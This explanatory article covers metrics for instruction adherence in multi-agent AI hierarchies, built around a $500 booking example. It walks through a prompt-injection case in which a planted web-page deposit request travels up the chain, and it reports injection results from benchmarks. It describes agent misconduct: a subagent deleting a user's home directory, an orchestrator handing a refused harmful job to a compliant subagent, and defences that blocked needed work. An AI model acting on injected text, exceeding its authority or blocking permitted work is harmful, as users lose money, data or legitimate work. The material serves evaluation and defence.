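# Measuring instruction adherence in agent hierarchies with per-hop and end-to-end metrics

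## What a hop is, and why one score is not enough

An agent hierarchy is a system in which one AI agent delegates work to other agents, which report back to it and may delegate further. An agent is a language model together with software that lets it call tools, such as programs that fetch web pages, edit files, send messages or move money. The orchestrator is the agent at the top, which receives the user's request and delegates parts of it. A subagent is any agent that receives its task from another agent. Developers build hierarchies because each agent then has less text to process, and because they can specialise or replace one agent without changing the rest.

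Some of the instructions people give such a system are limits, such as a budget, a list of permitted recipients, or an action that has to wait for approval. An evaluator can score whether the system keeps to these limits at every handover between agents, or once for the whole run. The two scores can differ, and anyone who runs or judges such a measurement needs to know why.

### How work moves through a hierarchy

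*AOrchestra* (2026) formalises a design in which the orchestrator chooses at each step whether to use a tool itself, delegate a subtask or end the run. Delegating is technically another tool call, and it gives the subagent a brief, usually in ordinary prose. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes the interface between orchestrator and subagent as "fundamentally a prompt", which the subagent interprets in its own context (the text a model has before it as it works). Separate contexts keep the orchestrator's from filling up with the details of every subtask.

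It also means that the subagent lacks whatever the brief leaves out. In the system behind *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), which writes mathematics for a proof checker, a subagent cannot see the orchestrator's conversation and acts only on the instructions, notes and files the orchestrator gives it. Longer chains make this worse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that each handover may compress, transform or lose context, and that the subagent at the end may call a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool then cannot determine whose limits apply.

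A hop is one handover between agents, either of an instruction down the hierarchy or of a report back up. The step from the last agent to an action is also a hop. The trace is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results in a run, and every score discussed here is based on it. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing agent systems, treats the trace as a tree because an orchestrator may have several subagents at work, each with subagents of its own. Flattening the trace into a single sequence loses the information about who delegated what to whom.

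### A booking with a $500 limit

Suppose a user wants a meeting room for twelve people on 14 May and tells the orchestrator to spend at most $500. The operator, the company that deployed the system, has added a rule of its own: pay only approved vendors. These two are the root instructions, the instructions set at the top that bind every layer below. The orchestrator alone holds the payment tool. It delegates the search to a manager, which compares offers, and the manager delegates the browsing to a reader of web pages. A simple run has five hops:

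1. The orchestrator briefs the manager.
2. The manager briefs the reader.
3. The reader reports to the manager.
4. The manager reports to the orchestrator.
5. The orchestrator calls the payment tool.

Messages in this chain differ in authority, and root instructions have the most. A request from a delegating agent binds the agent below it, but only within the root instructions. Text that an agent finds on a web page has no authority. OpenAI and Anthropic have published similar rules. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. An assistant that delegates must also ensure that its subagents, and any subagents they use, work under the same agreed scope, which can include a maximum cost. (OpenAI uses "root" for its own fixed rules, which no user or operator can override. Here it means only the top of the hierarchy.)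 Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), an orchestrating Claude acts as an operator or user for its subagents and treats anything they return as information, not as an instruction.

But an orchestrator's authority over its subagents comes from the user. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of delegated office work, states the principle that delegation may copy or narrow the authority the user granted, but may not create or widen any. If the manager tells the reader that $800 would be fine, that doesn't give anyone permission to spend $800. Two kinds of obedience therefore need separate names: local adherence is doing what the immediately delegating agent asked, and root adherence is acting within the root instructions, whatever the delegating agent asked. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of conflicting layers in which a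 subagent's feedback contradicts a system-level requirement, and the agent that receives it has to decide which to follow.

### One failure on the way down, one on the way up

The manager has the $500 limit but leaves it out of its brief to the reader, which gives only the date, the headcount, the need for a projector and the list of approved vendors. The reader returns the best-equipped room it could find, at $640.

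Summaries tend to lose restrictions even when nobody attacks the system. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured how well handoff summaries preserved the facts that the next agent needed and the phrases restricting how it could use them. On a scale where 1 means that every restricting phrase survived verbatim, summaries without a tight word limit scored about 0.80. With a limit of 25 words, the score fell to about 0.57, while the facts survived almost intact. A restriction can also stay in the text but lose its force. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a handoff that mentions a missing security approval but calls it a formality, after which the next agent requests the forbidden action. In the booking, the equivalent would be a brief saying that the client hopes to stay around $500.

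The other failure starts at the bottom of the hierarchy. One of the web pages the reader opens contains an injected instruction, which is text an attacker planted so that an agent would take it as an instruction. It tells the agent to send a $150 deposit to a firm called QuickHold before a room can be held. The reader lists the deposit among the booking conditions. The manager copies it into its own report, which no longer shows that the sentence came from a web page, and the orchestrator pays. A check on spending alone would pass the payment because the amount is well inside the limit, but QuickHold is not an approved vendor.

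Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, call these two kinds of failure loss and tampering, and argue that they need different remedies. Tampering can also happen on the way down, if an attacker rewrites a brief. In their experiment, the orchestrator extracted the user's requirements into a list, and ordinary code signed the list so that any later change would show. When an attacker altered the lists in transit, none of the runs with signed lists broke a requirement, compared with 79.2% of runs with unsigned lists. But signing could not help if the list was already wrong when it was signed. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, one adversarial line placed before the signing raised the share of runs ending in a violation from 14.6% to 37.5%.

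### Scoring the hop and scoring the run

A per-hop metric scores what happened at one handover or inside one agent. In the booking, an evaluator might record whether the $500 limit reached the reader, or whether the reader passed the QuickHold request upwards. An end-to-end metric scores the whole run, for example on whether the system booked a room for $500 or less and paid only approved vendors. It can judge the run by its result or by everything done on the way, and this choice can change the score. If the orchestrator pays $640 and then obtains a refund, the run passes a check of the final balance but fails a check of every payment.

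In the earlier run where the manager dropped the limit, the manager forwards the $640 offer. The orchestrator still has the user's instruction, so it checks the offer against the limit, declines, and asks for something cheaper. The reader finds an approved room at $430, and the orchestrator pays for it. The run is an end-to-end success even though the manager's brief failed at its hop, because the orchestrator caught the error later.

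Sun and colleagues produced this pattern under controlled conditions. They replayed 64 handoff notes, 95.3% of which no longer presented a blocking condition as binding, through agents that had to choose an action. With plain instructions, the agents chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. When the researchers added a prompt to check authorisation first, the rate fell to 1.6%, even though the notes were the same. An evaluator who saw only the second result would have concluded that the handoffs were fine.

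The amount of damage at the hops also does not predict how bad the outcomes will be. In the same study, notes that had been compressed repeatedly lost the blocking condition in 97.2% of cases and led to forbidden actions in 31.9%. Notes that deferred the problem to another owner lost the condition less often (76.7%) but led to forbidden actions about twice as often (60.8%).

The opposite disagreement is harder to anticipate. It can happen if the orchestrator doesn't pass on the $500 limit because it plans to check the price when it pays. It asks the manager for a suitable room from an approved vendor, with the listed price and a payment link, and the manager asks the reader for the same. The reader reports the listed price of $480, and the manager passes it on correctly. The orchestrator sees that the price is under the limit and uses the link, but the checkout adds a $90 cleaning fee, so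 the system spends $570. Both subagents did what the agent above them asked, and the orchestrator approved a price that was acceptable on the figures it had, so a per-hop metric of local adherence gives full marks to a run that broke a root instruction.

A different per-hop metric, one that records whether each handoff passes on the limit on total spending, would have flagged this run at the first handoff, the orchestrator's brief. In the hierarchies that Xu and colleagues tested, more than 70% of losses of a user's constraint happened at the first handoff, regardless of how many levels lay below it.

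### Three measures inherited from single agents

Most current practice descends from measures designed for one agent working alone. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built simulated email, banking, travel and Slack environments in which an agent carries out a user task, such as paying a bill, while some of the data it reads may contain an attack. The attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account, is the injection task. A user task paired with an injection task makes one security case. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, and defined three measures:

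- Benign utility is the fraction of user tasks that the model solves when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the fraction of security cases in which the agent solves the user task correctly "without any adversarial side effects".
- Targeted attack success rate is the fraction of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Code determines each of these from the agent's output and the state of the environment. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

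Under these definitions, a security case can count towards utility under attack, attack success, or neither, but not both. Out of 100 cases, an agent might carry out the attacker's goal in 20, complete the user's task without doing so in 65, and do neither in 15. An agent can therefore have a low attack success rate and still complete very few tasks. Some later authors count utility even when the attack succeeds. Hierarchies also need versions of all three measures that cover several layers.

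AgentDojo is still used as a benchmark, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports results on it for 13 models from six providers. If AgentDojo's measures were applied unchanged to the booking, they would record the QuickHold payment as one successful attack, but not that the reader and the manager both let the request through. They could miss the cleaning fee problem entirely. There was no attacker, so only benign utility applies, and if the task's check only confirms that the system booked a room, the $570 run counts as a success.

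### What people use the scores for

Someone deciding whether to release a system needs an end-to-end score for the hierarchy as it will run, because tests of its parts can be very misleading. The 600 tasks in MasDrift contain no attacks. Each asks for some preparation, such as drafting a batch of vendor payments, and reserves certain actions, such as issuing those payments, for the user's approval. In hierarchies made up entirely of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, agents took a reserved action in 1.0% of tasks. When Xu and colleagues kept Sol as the lead agent but used the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano for execution, the rate was 24.9%.

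In the per-hop results, Sol-only systems lost the user's constraint on the way to the acting agent in 44.7% of runs across all the multi-agent arrangements that Xu and colleagues tried. Most of those runs avoided a violation only because the acting agent held back without being told to. Xu and colleagues call a run a near miss when the constraint has been lost but not yet violated. The true rate of loss may be higher, because the model that judged it found only 83% of the losses that human raters had marked in a validation sample. An end-to-end score that is good because of near misses can fall when someone replaces the last agent.

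Averages can also hide a problem that matters to a release decision. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes five injection tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to running a malicious script. Attacks against a late-2024 model succeeded 57% of the time on average. That average gives a harmless email the same weight as a script that could open the user's computer to further attacks. It is also based on one attempt per task, and it rose to 80% with 25 attempts at each.

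An end-to-end score is also close to useless by itself for finding the fault. In July 2026 a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. The damage was obvious, but the repair depended on learning, as OpenAI did, that the agent had been running with access to the whole file system, which the user's request had never authorised. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, gave the same harmful request to hierarchies built with two software frameworks, and both carried it out. In one, the orchestrator recognised the harm, but the subagent received only its own small step and went ahead. In the other, the orchestrator did not detect the harm, and when a subagent refused, it passed the job to another subagent that did it. The attack success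 rate is identical for the two, but a fix for one would miss the fault in the other. It is difficult to define what makes a particular step the cause of a violation.

People comparing designs need both per-hop and end-to-end scores, along with a measure of completed work. When Xu and colleagues deepened their hierarchies from one level to three, completion rose by 4.6 points, but the rate of unauthorised actions also rose, from 2.7% to 19.8%. The per-hop record shows that losses of the constraint did not increase with depth. The deeper hierarchies had more agents that could act after the constraint was lost, but they also had more handovers and tool calls, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

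The same study compared two defences. The first passed down the chain a policy that each agent could narrow but not widen, and it eliminated unauthorised actions. The second checked every call against the user's original request and allowed a few. Judged on violations alone, the first defence is better, but its agents narrowed the policy so far that it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 points. The second changed completion by at most 4.5 points in either direction.

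## Scoring a single hop

To score one hop, an evaluator has to decide what counts as adherence, where the hop's input comes from, and how to turn the agent's behaviour into a number. Changing any of these choices can change the score even if the agent stays the same.

### Local or root standard

Suppose, for the moment, that the reader in the booking example can place bookings itself. Judged by both local and root adherence, its behaviour falls into one of four cells:

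| | Keeps to the root instructions | Breaks a root instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the manager asked | The manager asks for a room with a projector for up to $500, and the reader books one at $430. | The manager says that $800 would be fine, and the reader books a room at $640. |
| Does not do what the manager asked | The manager says to book the $640 room, and the reader refuses because of the $500 limit. | The manager asks for a room with a projector for up to $500, and the reader books one without a projector at $640. |

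A release decision depends mainly on the right-hand column, because users care whether the system broke their limits, whatever the manager asked for. Local adherence is more useful for judging the subagent as a component, because a subagent that ignores good briefs needs a different fix from one that follows bad briefs.

The table assumes that the reader knew about the $500 limit. If the manager's brief left it out, every cell means something different. The $430 booking met the limit by luck, and the same reader might spend $640 next time. The $640 booking with a projector was the manager's failure, and making the reader more obedient would not prevent it. A reader that refused the $640 room can't have been following a limit it had never seen, so it may have failed at the task or may be cautious about spending in general. Similar caution explains most of the near misses that Xu and colleagues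 counted. The last cell is a failure by both standards, but only the missing projector is the reader's fault.

For each hop, the evaluator also needs to know whether the root instruction was in the agent's context when it acted. Otherwise, the root adherence score doesn't distinguish agents that broke a limit from agents that were never given it.

Passing on an instruction and obeying it also need separate scores. A manager can copy the $500 limit into its brief word for word and then recommend a $640 room. The orchestrator in the cleaning fee example compared the listed price with the limit but didn't pass the limit on. A hop between agents needs a score for passing the instruction on, and the hop from the last agent to an action needs one for obeying it. An agent in the middle needs both scores because it passes the limit on and also makes choices under it.

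### Where the hop's input comes from

In an isolated test, the evaluator writes the brief and gives it to one agent with nothing else running. This gives the most control, because the evaluator can send the same brief to ten models, or change one sentence and see what difference it makes. But briefs written for a test tend to be tidier than those an orchestrator writes, and the context around them is usually shorter. Context length alone can greatly affect adherence. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) told Google's open model Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English, and a later user message asked for French. The model followed the English-only rule 61.7% of the time with one unrelated exchange in between, and never with eight.

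A replay sends the agent messages that were recorded in earlier runs, as Sun and colleagues did with their 64 handoff notes. The wording is realistic, and every agent under test gets the same input. However, the recorded agents can't react. If the reader asks the manager whether there is a price limit, the recording contains no answer, so a subagent that handles missing information well gets no credit for it. Recordings also go out of date when someone replaces the upstream model, since the new one will write different briefs.

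Observing live runs avoids both problems but gives up control over the input. It also tests a late hop only if the instruction survived the earlier ones. Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, planted a code in live teams and looked for it in each agent's output. In one type of team, they could observe 64 hops at which an agent running Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B had the code to pass on, but only 37 for Llama 3.1 8B, because the Llama agents had more often lost it earlier. A hop rate from live runs should therefore be reported with the number of times the instruction reached the hop. The runs in which the instruction reaches a late hop may also be the easier ones.

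An evaluator can also isolate the orchestrator by replacing everything below it. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated workers. It gives a model a set of subtasks, a map of which subtasks need the results of others, a limit on each agent's context and a maximum number of agents. The model returns a plan that assigns every subtask to an agent. Wherever a result has to pass from one agent to another, the plan must include a transfer and the share of the result to keep. A deterministic program then works through the plan without running any subagents. If a required transfer is missing, the program records the omission and halves the quality of what the next subtask receives.

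Since the workers are identical for every plan, differences in score come from the plan. With 10 subtasks, the nine models Ren and colleagues tested omitted an average of 0 to 0.43 transfers per plan. With 100 subtasks, the averages ranged from 0.07 to 22.7. At 1,000 subtasks, Claude Opus 4.8 declared 44% of the required transfers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declared all of them.

Simulation used 1.3% of the tokens that real runs used and took 10.3% of the time. Simulated scores correlated at 0.816 with the quality of real runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but only six models were compared, and leaving out one at a time moves the correlation anywhere from 0.42 to 0.95. For missing transfers, the measure closest to a hop score, the correlation was 0.664. This was the weakest of seven comparisons of orchestration behaviour, and with six models it could easily be chance. Ren and colleagues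 recommend using the simulator for a first screening and then validating in the real framework, which seems right.

This kind of test can also measure only so much. A plan may keep half of a result, but the simulation doesn't determine whether that half includes the $500 limit. OrchBench can score whether information has a route to the agent that needs it, but not whether the agent obeys.

### Turning behaviour into a score

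A few lines of code can check a price against the $500 limit. An instruction to keep a client's plans confidential is harder to check mechanically, so evaluators often use a language model with a rubric as the judge.

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, propose a rubric-based measure called the Contextualized Role Adherence Score. For each query, one language model writes descriptions of what a score of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 would look like on four axes, and another model scores the agent's run against them:

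- Goal alignment is whether the agent's steps advance the task and it refuses requests that don't belong to it.
- Role consistency is whether it keeps to the role it was given, including under pressure from a user.
- Knowledge boundary adherence is whether its claims stay within the intended scope and express uncertainty where they should.
- Constraint compliance is whether it avoids breaking any explicit constraint.

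The overall score is the plain average of the four axis scores. Wan and colleagues designed it because team success rates hide violations by single agents, but an average can hide them too. A manager that scores 5 on three axes and 1 on constraint compliance gets 4.0, the same as a manager that scores 4 on everything. Anyone measuring adherence to limits should report constraint compliance separately.

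The rubric ranks an agent's system instruction above requests from users and other agents, so an agent loses points for following another agent against its own standing instructions. A model writes the rubric from the agent's own role prompt and task, so the rubric measures adherence to the root instructions only if they appear there. If the manager never mentioned the $500 limit, the rubric won't contain it, and the reader could score 5 for constraint compliance on a $640 booking. An evaluator who wants to measure root adherence has to add the root instructions to the rubric-writing model's prompt.

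Strict scoring avoids the averaging problem by giving no partial credit. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* uses it in ManyIH-Bench, a benchmark of 853 tasks. Each task contains conflicting instructions labelled by priority, with up to 12 priority levels. A model passes a task only if it follows every instruction that takes precedence in a conflict. On the 427 coding tasks, the code must also work. The best of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of tasks.

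A strict score falls as instructions accumulate, even if the agent is just as reliable on each one. The tasks outside coding have an average of 12.8 instructions, and a model that satisfied each of 13 instructions 95% of the time, independently, would satisfy all 13 only about half the time. A strict score below 50% therefore doesn't mean that the model gets priorities wrong more than half the time. Strict scores also aren't comparable between hops whose briefs contain different numbers of instructions.

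Strict scores also depend on test details unrelated to the agent's place in a hierarchy. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks with reasoning switched off and 60.9% with reasoning effort set to high. GPT-5.4 dropped 8.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 8.0 when the prompt expressed priority as scores, where the highest number wins, instead of ranks, where 1 wins. The order of the models hardly changed. Shifting the priority numbers by up to 3, without changing their order, changed the pass/fail result on at least 8% of coding tasks for five of six models. Strict scores are therefore more useful for choosing a model than for predicting how often it will fail, unless the test uses the same settings and wording as the deployed system.

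A pass or fail score also doesn't show why the agent failed. Kariyappa and Suh divide compliance into three stages: a model has to identify the relevant instructions in its context, resolve any conflict between them, and carry out the result in its response. In their main experiment, code first checks whether the response complied. If it did not, another model reads the tested model's written reasoning and assigns the failure to the earliest stage that failed.

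Suppose the manager has the $500 limit and recommends the $640 room anyway. If it never mentions the limit in its reasoning, it failed at identification. If it mentions the limit but decides that the reader's praise for the room matters more, it failed at resolving the conflict. It may also conclude that the room is too expensive and then write a report recommending it. Kariyappa and Suh found real examples of this last case. In one, a model noted in its reasoning that its response must not contain a secret access code, and then wrote pseudocode that contained it.

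The stage that fails most often depends on the model, the task and the length of the context. On rules about format, such as word counts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's errors came mostly from failing to resolve the conflict when nothing separated the two instructions. As more unrelated exchanges came between them, it increasingly failed to identify the higher-priority instruction. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on attempts to extract secrets, it had usually reasoned to the right decision but didn't carry it out. These failures need different fixes. Repeating the $500 limit next to the request might help an agent that overlooks it, but an agent that reasons correctly and then answers wrongly needs a check on its output.

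The method requires access to a model's written reasoning, which Kariyappa and Suh treat as fallible evidence of how the model decided. It also assumes that the instruction was in the model's context. In a hierarchy, the evaluator has to confirm this first, or it will count a manager's omission as the receiving agent's failure to identify the instruction.

### AgentCollabBench

Mazumder and colleagues' benchmark, AgentCollabBench, measures obeying and carrying separately in live teams. It has 900 tasks, each with two to six agents, in software engineering, data engineering and DevOps (deploying and running software). Gemini 3 Flash drafted most of the tasks, and two human reviewers had to accept each draft. All four tested models are small and well behind the current frontier, so their ranking matters less here than how the measures behave.

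The Instruction Decay Rate measures obeying. The researchers put a constraint in one agent's system prompt and had other agents invite it, mildly and then more strongly, to break the constraint. A judge model then labelled each of the agent's turns:

Instruction Decay Rate = constrained turns that violate the rule ÷ all constrained turns evaluated

An agent that gives way in 2 of 20 turns scores 10%. Agreeing to break the rule "just this once" counts as a violation. Despite the name, the formula doesn't measure time, so an agent that breaks the rule at once can get the same score as one that breaks it at the end. The pressure also comes from colleagues, and an agent might give way more readily to the agent that delegated its task.

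Radioactive Tracer Durability measures carrying. The researchers gave the first agent a unique string, such as DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5, and searched for it in every agent's output. They numbered the agents by layer, starting from 0 for those that receive messages from nobody:

Radioactive Tracer Durability = deepest layer at which the string appears ÷ deepest layer in the team

If the team has layers 0 to 4 and the string gets no further than layer 2, the score is 50%. The formula uses only the deepest layer the string reaches, so it can overstate how widely a branching team passed the string on. If the bottom layer has four agents and only one receives the string, the team still scores 100%. An evaluator who needs every acting agent to have the $500 limit should count the agents that received it.

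Mazumder and colleagues also calculated how often the string disappeared at a single hop, given that the sending agent's output contained it. The table shows this rate for chains, where each agent passes work to the next, and for converging teams, where several agents report to one that combines their work. The last column shows the share of variation in tracer durability explained by topology, the pattern of who sends messages to whom.

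| Model | Instruction Decay Rate | Tracer durability | Lost per hop, chain | Lost per hop, converging | Variation explained by topology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.9% | 94.0% | 3% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.5% | 84.5% | 8% | 27% | 15% |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 3.4% | 80.3% | 16% | 33% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% | 62.6% | 40% | 65% | 40% |

Two further measures ranked the models differently. GPT 4.1 mini resisted a planted falsehood best, treating it as true in 17.7% of responses. It also leaked less private information from one task into the next than any other model, though the differences in leakage between models were small enough to be due to chance.

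Obeying constraints and carrying the tracer need separate scores. The models rank in the same order on both, but a model can score well on one and poorly on the other in the same topology. In teams with irregular connections, GPT 4.1 mini had a tracer durability of 96% but also its highest Instruction Decay Rate, breaking constraints in 8.2% of turns. In converging teams, its tracer durability was only 49%, but it broke constraints in 2.5% of turns. Choosing between these topologies by tracer durability alone would mean picking the one where this model broke constraints about three times as often.

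The headline finding is that topology explains 7% to 40% of the variation in tracer durability, but much of this effect is a contrast between teams where agents must relay information and teams where they need not. Two of the five topologies hardly require agents to forward anything. When every agent hears from every other, the string doesn't have to survive a chain of handoffs, and all four models scored 100%. The researchers also wrote each task for a particular topology, so they never ran the same task in several.

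The comparison of chains with converging teams is more useful to someone building a hierarchy, because an orchestrator that merges reports from several subagents is a converging point. For every model, hops in converging teams lost the string 1.6 to 5 times as often as hops in chains. In 47 of the 90 converging runs that lost the string, the combining agent received it from at least one other agent but left it out. In one case, one of two reports said that all software images must come from an approved registry, but the combining agent wrote a complete deployment file without that rule. Another 22 runs lost the string before it reached the combining agent, and in 21 of these the first agent never wrote it in any message. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that most losses happen at the first handoff.

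The decay rates also depend on the judge. Two human annotators agreed on 89.3% of the turns they both labelled for constraint violations. They sometimes disagreed about what a constraint covered. One rule prohibited an agent from disabling a data-processing safeguard or setting its interval above 30 seconds, so that the system would process each item exactly once. The agent kept the interval at 10 seconds but gave up the exactly-once guarantee downstream. Only one annotator counted this as a violation, and the researchers ruled that it was one. An evaluator should decide in advance whether an instruction's stated purpose is part of the instruction.

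As judge, GPT 4.1 mini agreed with the reference annotator on 87.4% of turns, but it missed 19 violations and raised only 4 false alarms. The published scores come from a different judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, for which Mazumder and colleagues give no comparison with human labels. With rates as low as 0.9%, a few missed violations could change the result considerably.

Tracer durability needs no judge because code searches for an exact match, but this misses paraphrases. If the manager writes "keep it under five hundred dollars", a search for "$500" finds nothing, even though the brief states the limit. Mazumder and colleagues checked the 47 cases in which the combining agent dropped the string and found none of the string's words in its output. They take this to rule out paraphrase, but the check could not have caught an agent that stated the rule in other words, and they acknowledge elsewhere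 that the measure can miss such cases. Exact matching can also give a full score to a brief in which the agent repeats the string but calls the attached rule optional, as in the handoffs that Sun and colleagues studied. For a root instruction in ordinary prose, it is safer to check whether the next agent could work out from each brief what is forbidden.

### How much of the run the end-to-end check covers

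An end-to-end check needs the same care about what it examines. It can cover the final output (the answer the user sees), the final state (such as account balances, files and bookings), or the whole trace.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, argue for evaluating the whole trace. They use the term "constraint drift" when a safety constraint gradually stops governing what a system does as agents summarise, delegate and call tools. The constraint may still appear in the first prompt and the final explanation, and each agent may look compliant by its own standards, even though the constraint did not govern the action that mattered.

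In a replay of 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark of privacy leaks in multi-agent systems, private information appeared in 27.2% of final outputs and in messages between agents in 68.8% of runs. Filtering only the final output cut leakage there to 2.9% but left leakage between agents at 68.8%. A developer who checked only final outputs would have seen the problem almost disappear. Filtering every channel cut total exposure from 68.9% to 5.7%, although a replay can't show how well the agents would have worked without the filtered information.

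Checking the final state catches actions that an answer doesn't mention, but it misses damage that the system later undoes, like the refunded $640 payment in the booking example. *CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) describes a similar case, in which an agent makes a wrong transfer and then reverses it. If the network had failed before the reversal, the money would have stayed in the wrong account, so a run that passes this check may have avoided a loss only because nothing interrupted it.

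Michelakis and colleagues therefore score the path the agent takes. For each task, they list the valid sequences of tool calls and count any call that those sequences don't allow at that point as harmful. The harmful-call rate is the share of such calls among the agent's steps, excluding permitted calls that change nothing. In one task, an agent had to check whether a policy was in the terms of service before enforcing it. The agent enforced it without checking, but the final state was correct because the policy happened to be there. Across the legal compliance tasks, agents scored 100% on final state but only 0.41 out of 1 on how closely their steps matched a valid path, and they averaged 3.1 harmful calls per task.

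Path scores can be too strict for measuring adherence, though. Under the same definition, an agent that sends one message three times has made two harmful calls, even if no instruction forbids duplicates. An agent also loses points for using a valid method that the evaluator didn't think of. The evaluator has to write out the valid sequences for each task, which becomes difficult when an orchestrator can divide the work in many ways. For root adherence, it is usually enough to list what the root instructions forbid and search the trace for it.

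The instruction determines how much of the trace the evaluator has to search. A final-state check can establish whether the system booked a room for twelve people on 14 May, but the rule about approved vendors requires checking every payment, including refunded ones. For the $500 limit, the evaluator has to decide beforehand whether it applies to the final total or to the amount spent at any moment. An instruction to keep the client's name confidential may also cover messages between agents, but only if some of those agents aren't supposed to have the name. If all of them are, counting an internal message that contains it as a violation would inflate the score. The logs also have to include whatever the evaluator is checking for. Li and colleagues ask for logs that include memory writes, delegation chains and rejected actions as well as messages and tool calls.

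## Attack success and utility across several layers

In a hierarchy, one agent may read the attacker's text, another may repeat it, and a third may act on it. To apply any of AgentDojo's three measures meaningfully, the evaluator first has to define where the attack enters, which event counts as success, and which runs the denominator includes.

Suppose an evaluator runs the booking 200 times with the QuickHold request planted on a web page, and another 200 times with the same page but no request. The reader opens the page in every run. In 60 of the attacked runs, the reader passes the deposit request up as a condition of booking. The manager passes it on in 45 of those, and the orchestrator pays the deposit in 18.

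| Hop | Runs in which the request reached the hop | Runs in which it passed the hop | Conditional hop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader to manager | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Manager to orchestrator | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Orchestrator to payment | 45 | 18 | 40% |

A conditional hop rate is the share of runs in which the request passes a hop, out of those in which it reached the hop. The attack success rate (ASR) is 18 out of 200, or 9%. The three hop rates also multiply to 9%, because each row starts with exactly the runs that passed the row above. Rates from separate tests may not multiply to the ASR.

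The system completes the booking in 160 of the clean runs and 140 of the attacked runs. In 12 of those 140, it also pays QuickHold. For a hierarchy, the three measures become:

- Benign utility is the share of clean runs in which the hierarchy as a whole completes the user's task. Here it is 80%.
- ASR is the share of attacked runs in which any agent in the hierarchy carries out the attacker's goal, for a stated goal and entry point. Here it is 9%.
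- Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the hierarchy as a whole completes the user's task. It is 70% if runs that also paid the attacker count, and 64% if they don't.

ASR has to cover every agent because the orchestrator may not be the only one that can do harm. If the reader can submit web forms, it might give QuickHold the client's card number before it reports anything. An evaluator who watched only the payment tool would wrongly record the attack as failed.

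### Where the attack enters

The 9% applies to an attack that starts on a web page and must pass three hops. An attacker who could alter the manager's report would need to pass only one.

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attack's entry point matters in a hierarchy of two agents. A planner, which corresponds to the orchestrator, receives the user's request and divides it into subtasks. An executor carries these out with tools and reports back, and the planner can then plan again. The 84 user tasks come from AgentDojo, with revisions and with some tasks that never succeeded removed. The injection tests paired each task with ten harmful actions, such as setting up recurring payments to the attacker, and ten privacy leaks, for a total of 1,680 pairs. Code checked each run for the attacker's intended outcome.

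The attacker's text entered through either the planner's initial input, the planner's brief to the executor, or the executor's report to the planner. One set of tests used GPT-5-mini as the planner and GPT-5-nano as the executor, and the other used Gemini 2.5 Flash for both roles. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for harmful actions.

| Entry point | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's initial input | 82.0% | 88.6% |
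| Brief to the executor | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| Executor's report | 76.1% | 77.9% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that attacks on the planner are the most effective, probably because a misled planner misdirects all the work below it. The GPT results suggest that it also matters which agent reads the text first, since the two most effective entry points were the planner's own input and the executor's report, both of which the planner reads first. But the Gemini results don't fit this pattern, because the brief was a more effective entry point than the report. An evaluator can't assume that a ranking of entry points found with one model will hold for another.

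None of these entry points is equivalent to a poisoned web page. Text that the evaluator adds to a finished report skips the executor's decision whether to pass it on. In the booking example, this would be like counting only the 60 runs in which the reader had already let the request through, which would make the ASR 18 out of 60, or 30%, instead of 9%. The 9% figure estimates the risk from web pages. The 30% figure is closer to the risk from a compromised reader, though an attacker who controlled the reader could also choose how to present the request.

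A model's attack success rate (ASR) can differ greatly between entry points. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) tested DeepSeek Chat in four scenarios. Attacks through records already in the model's memory failed in all 24 runs. Attacks succeeded in all 8 runs in which they came in a tool's output, and in all 8 in which one agent summarised a poisoned web page for another. When the attack asked the agent to raise its own permissions first, it succeeded in 1 of 28 runs. The model's overall ASR was 25%, but this depends on the number of runs in each scenario. With equal numbers, it would have been about 51%.

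For a system of six agents, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 19% for attacks through user input and 31% for attacks through messages between agents. A filter on user input does not check the messages between agents, so a test that attacks only through user input would miss this gap.

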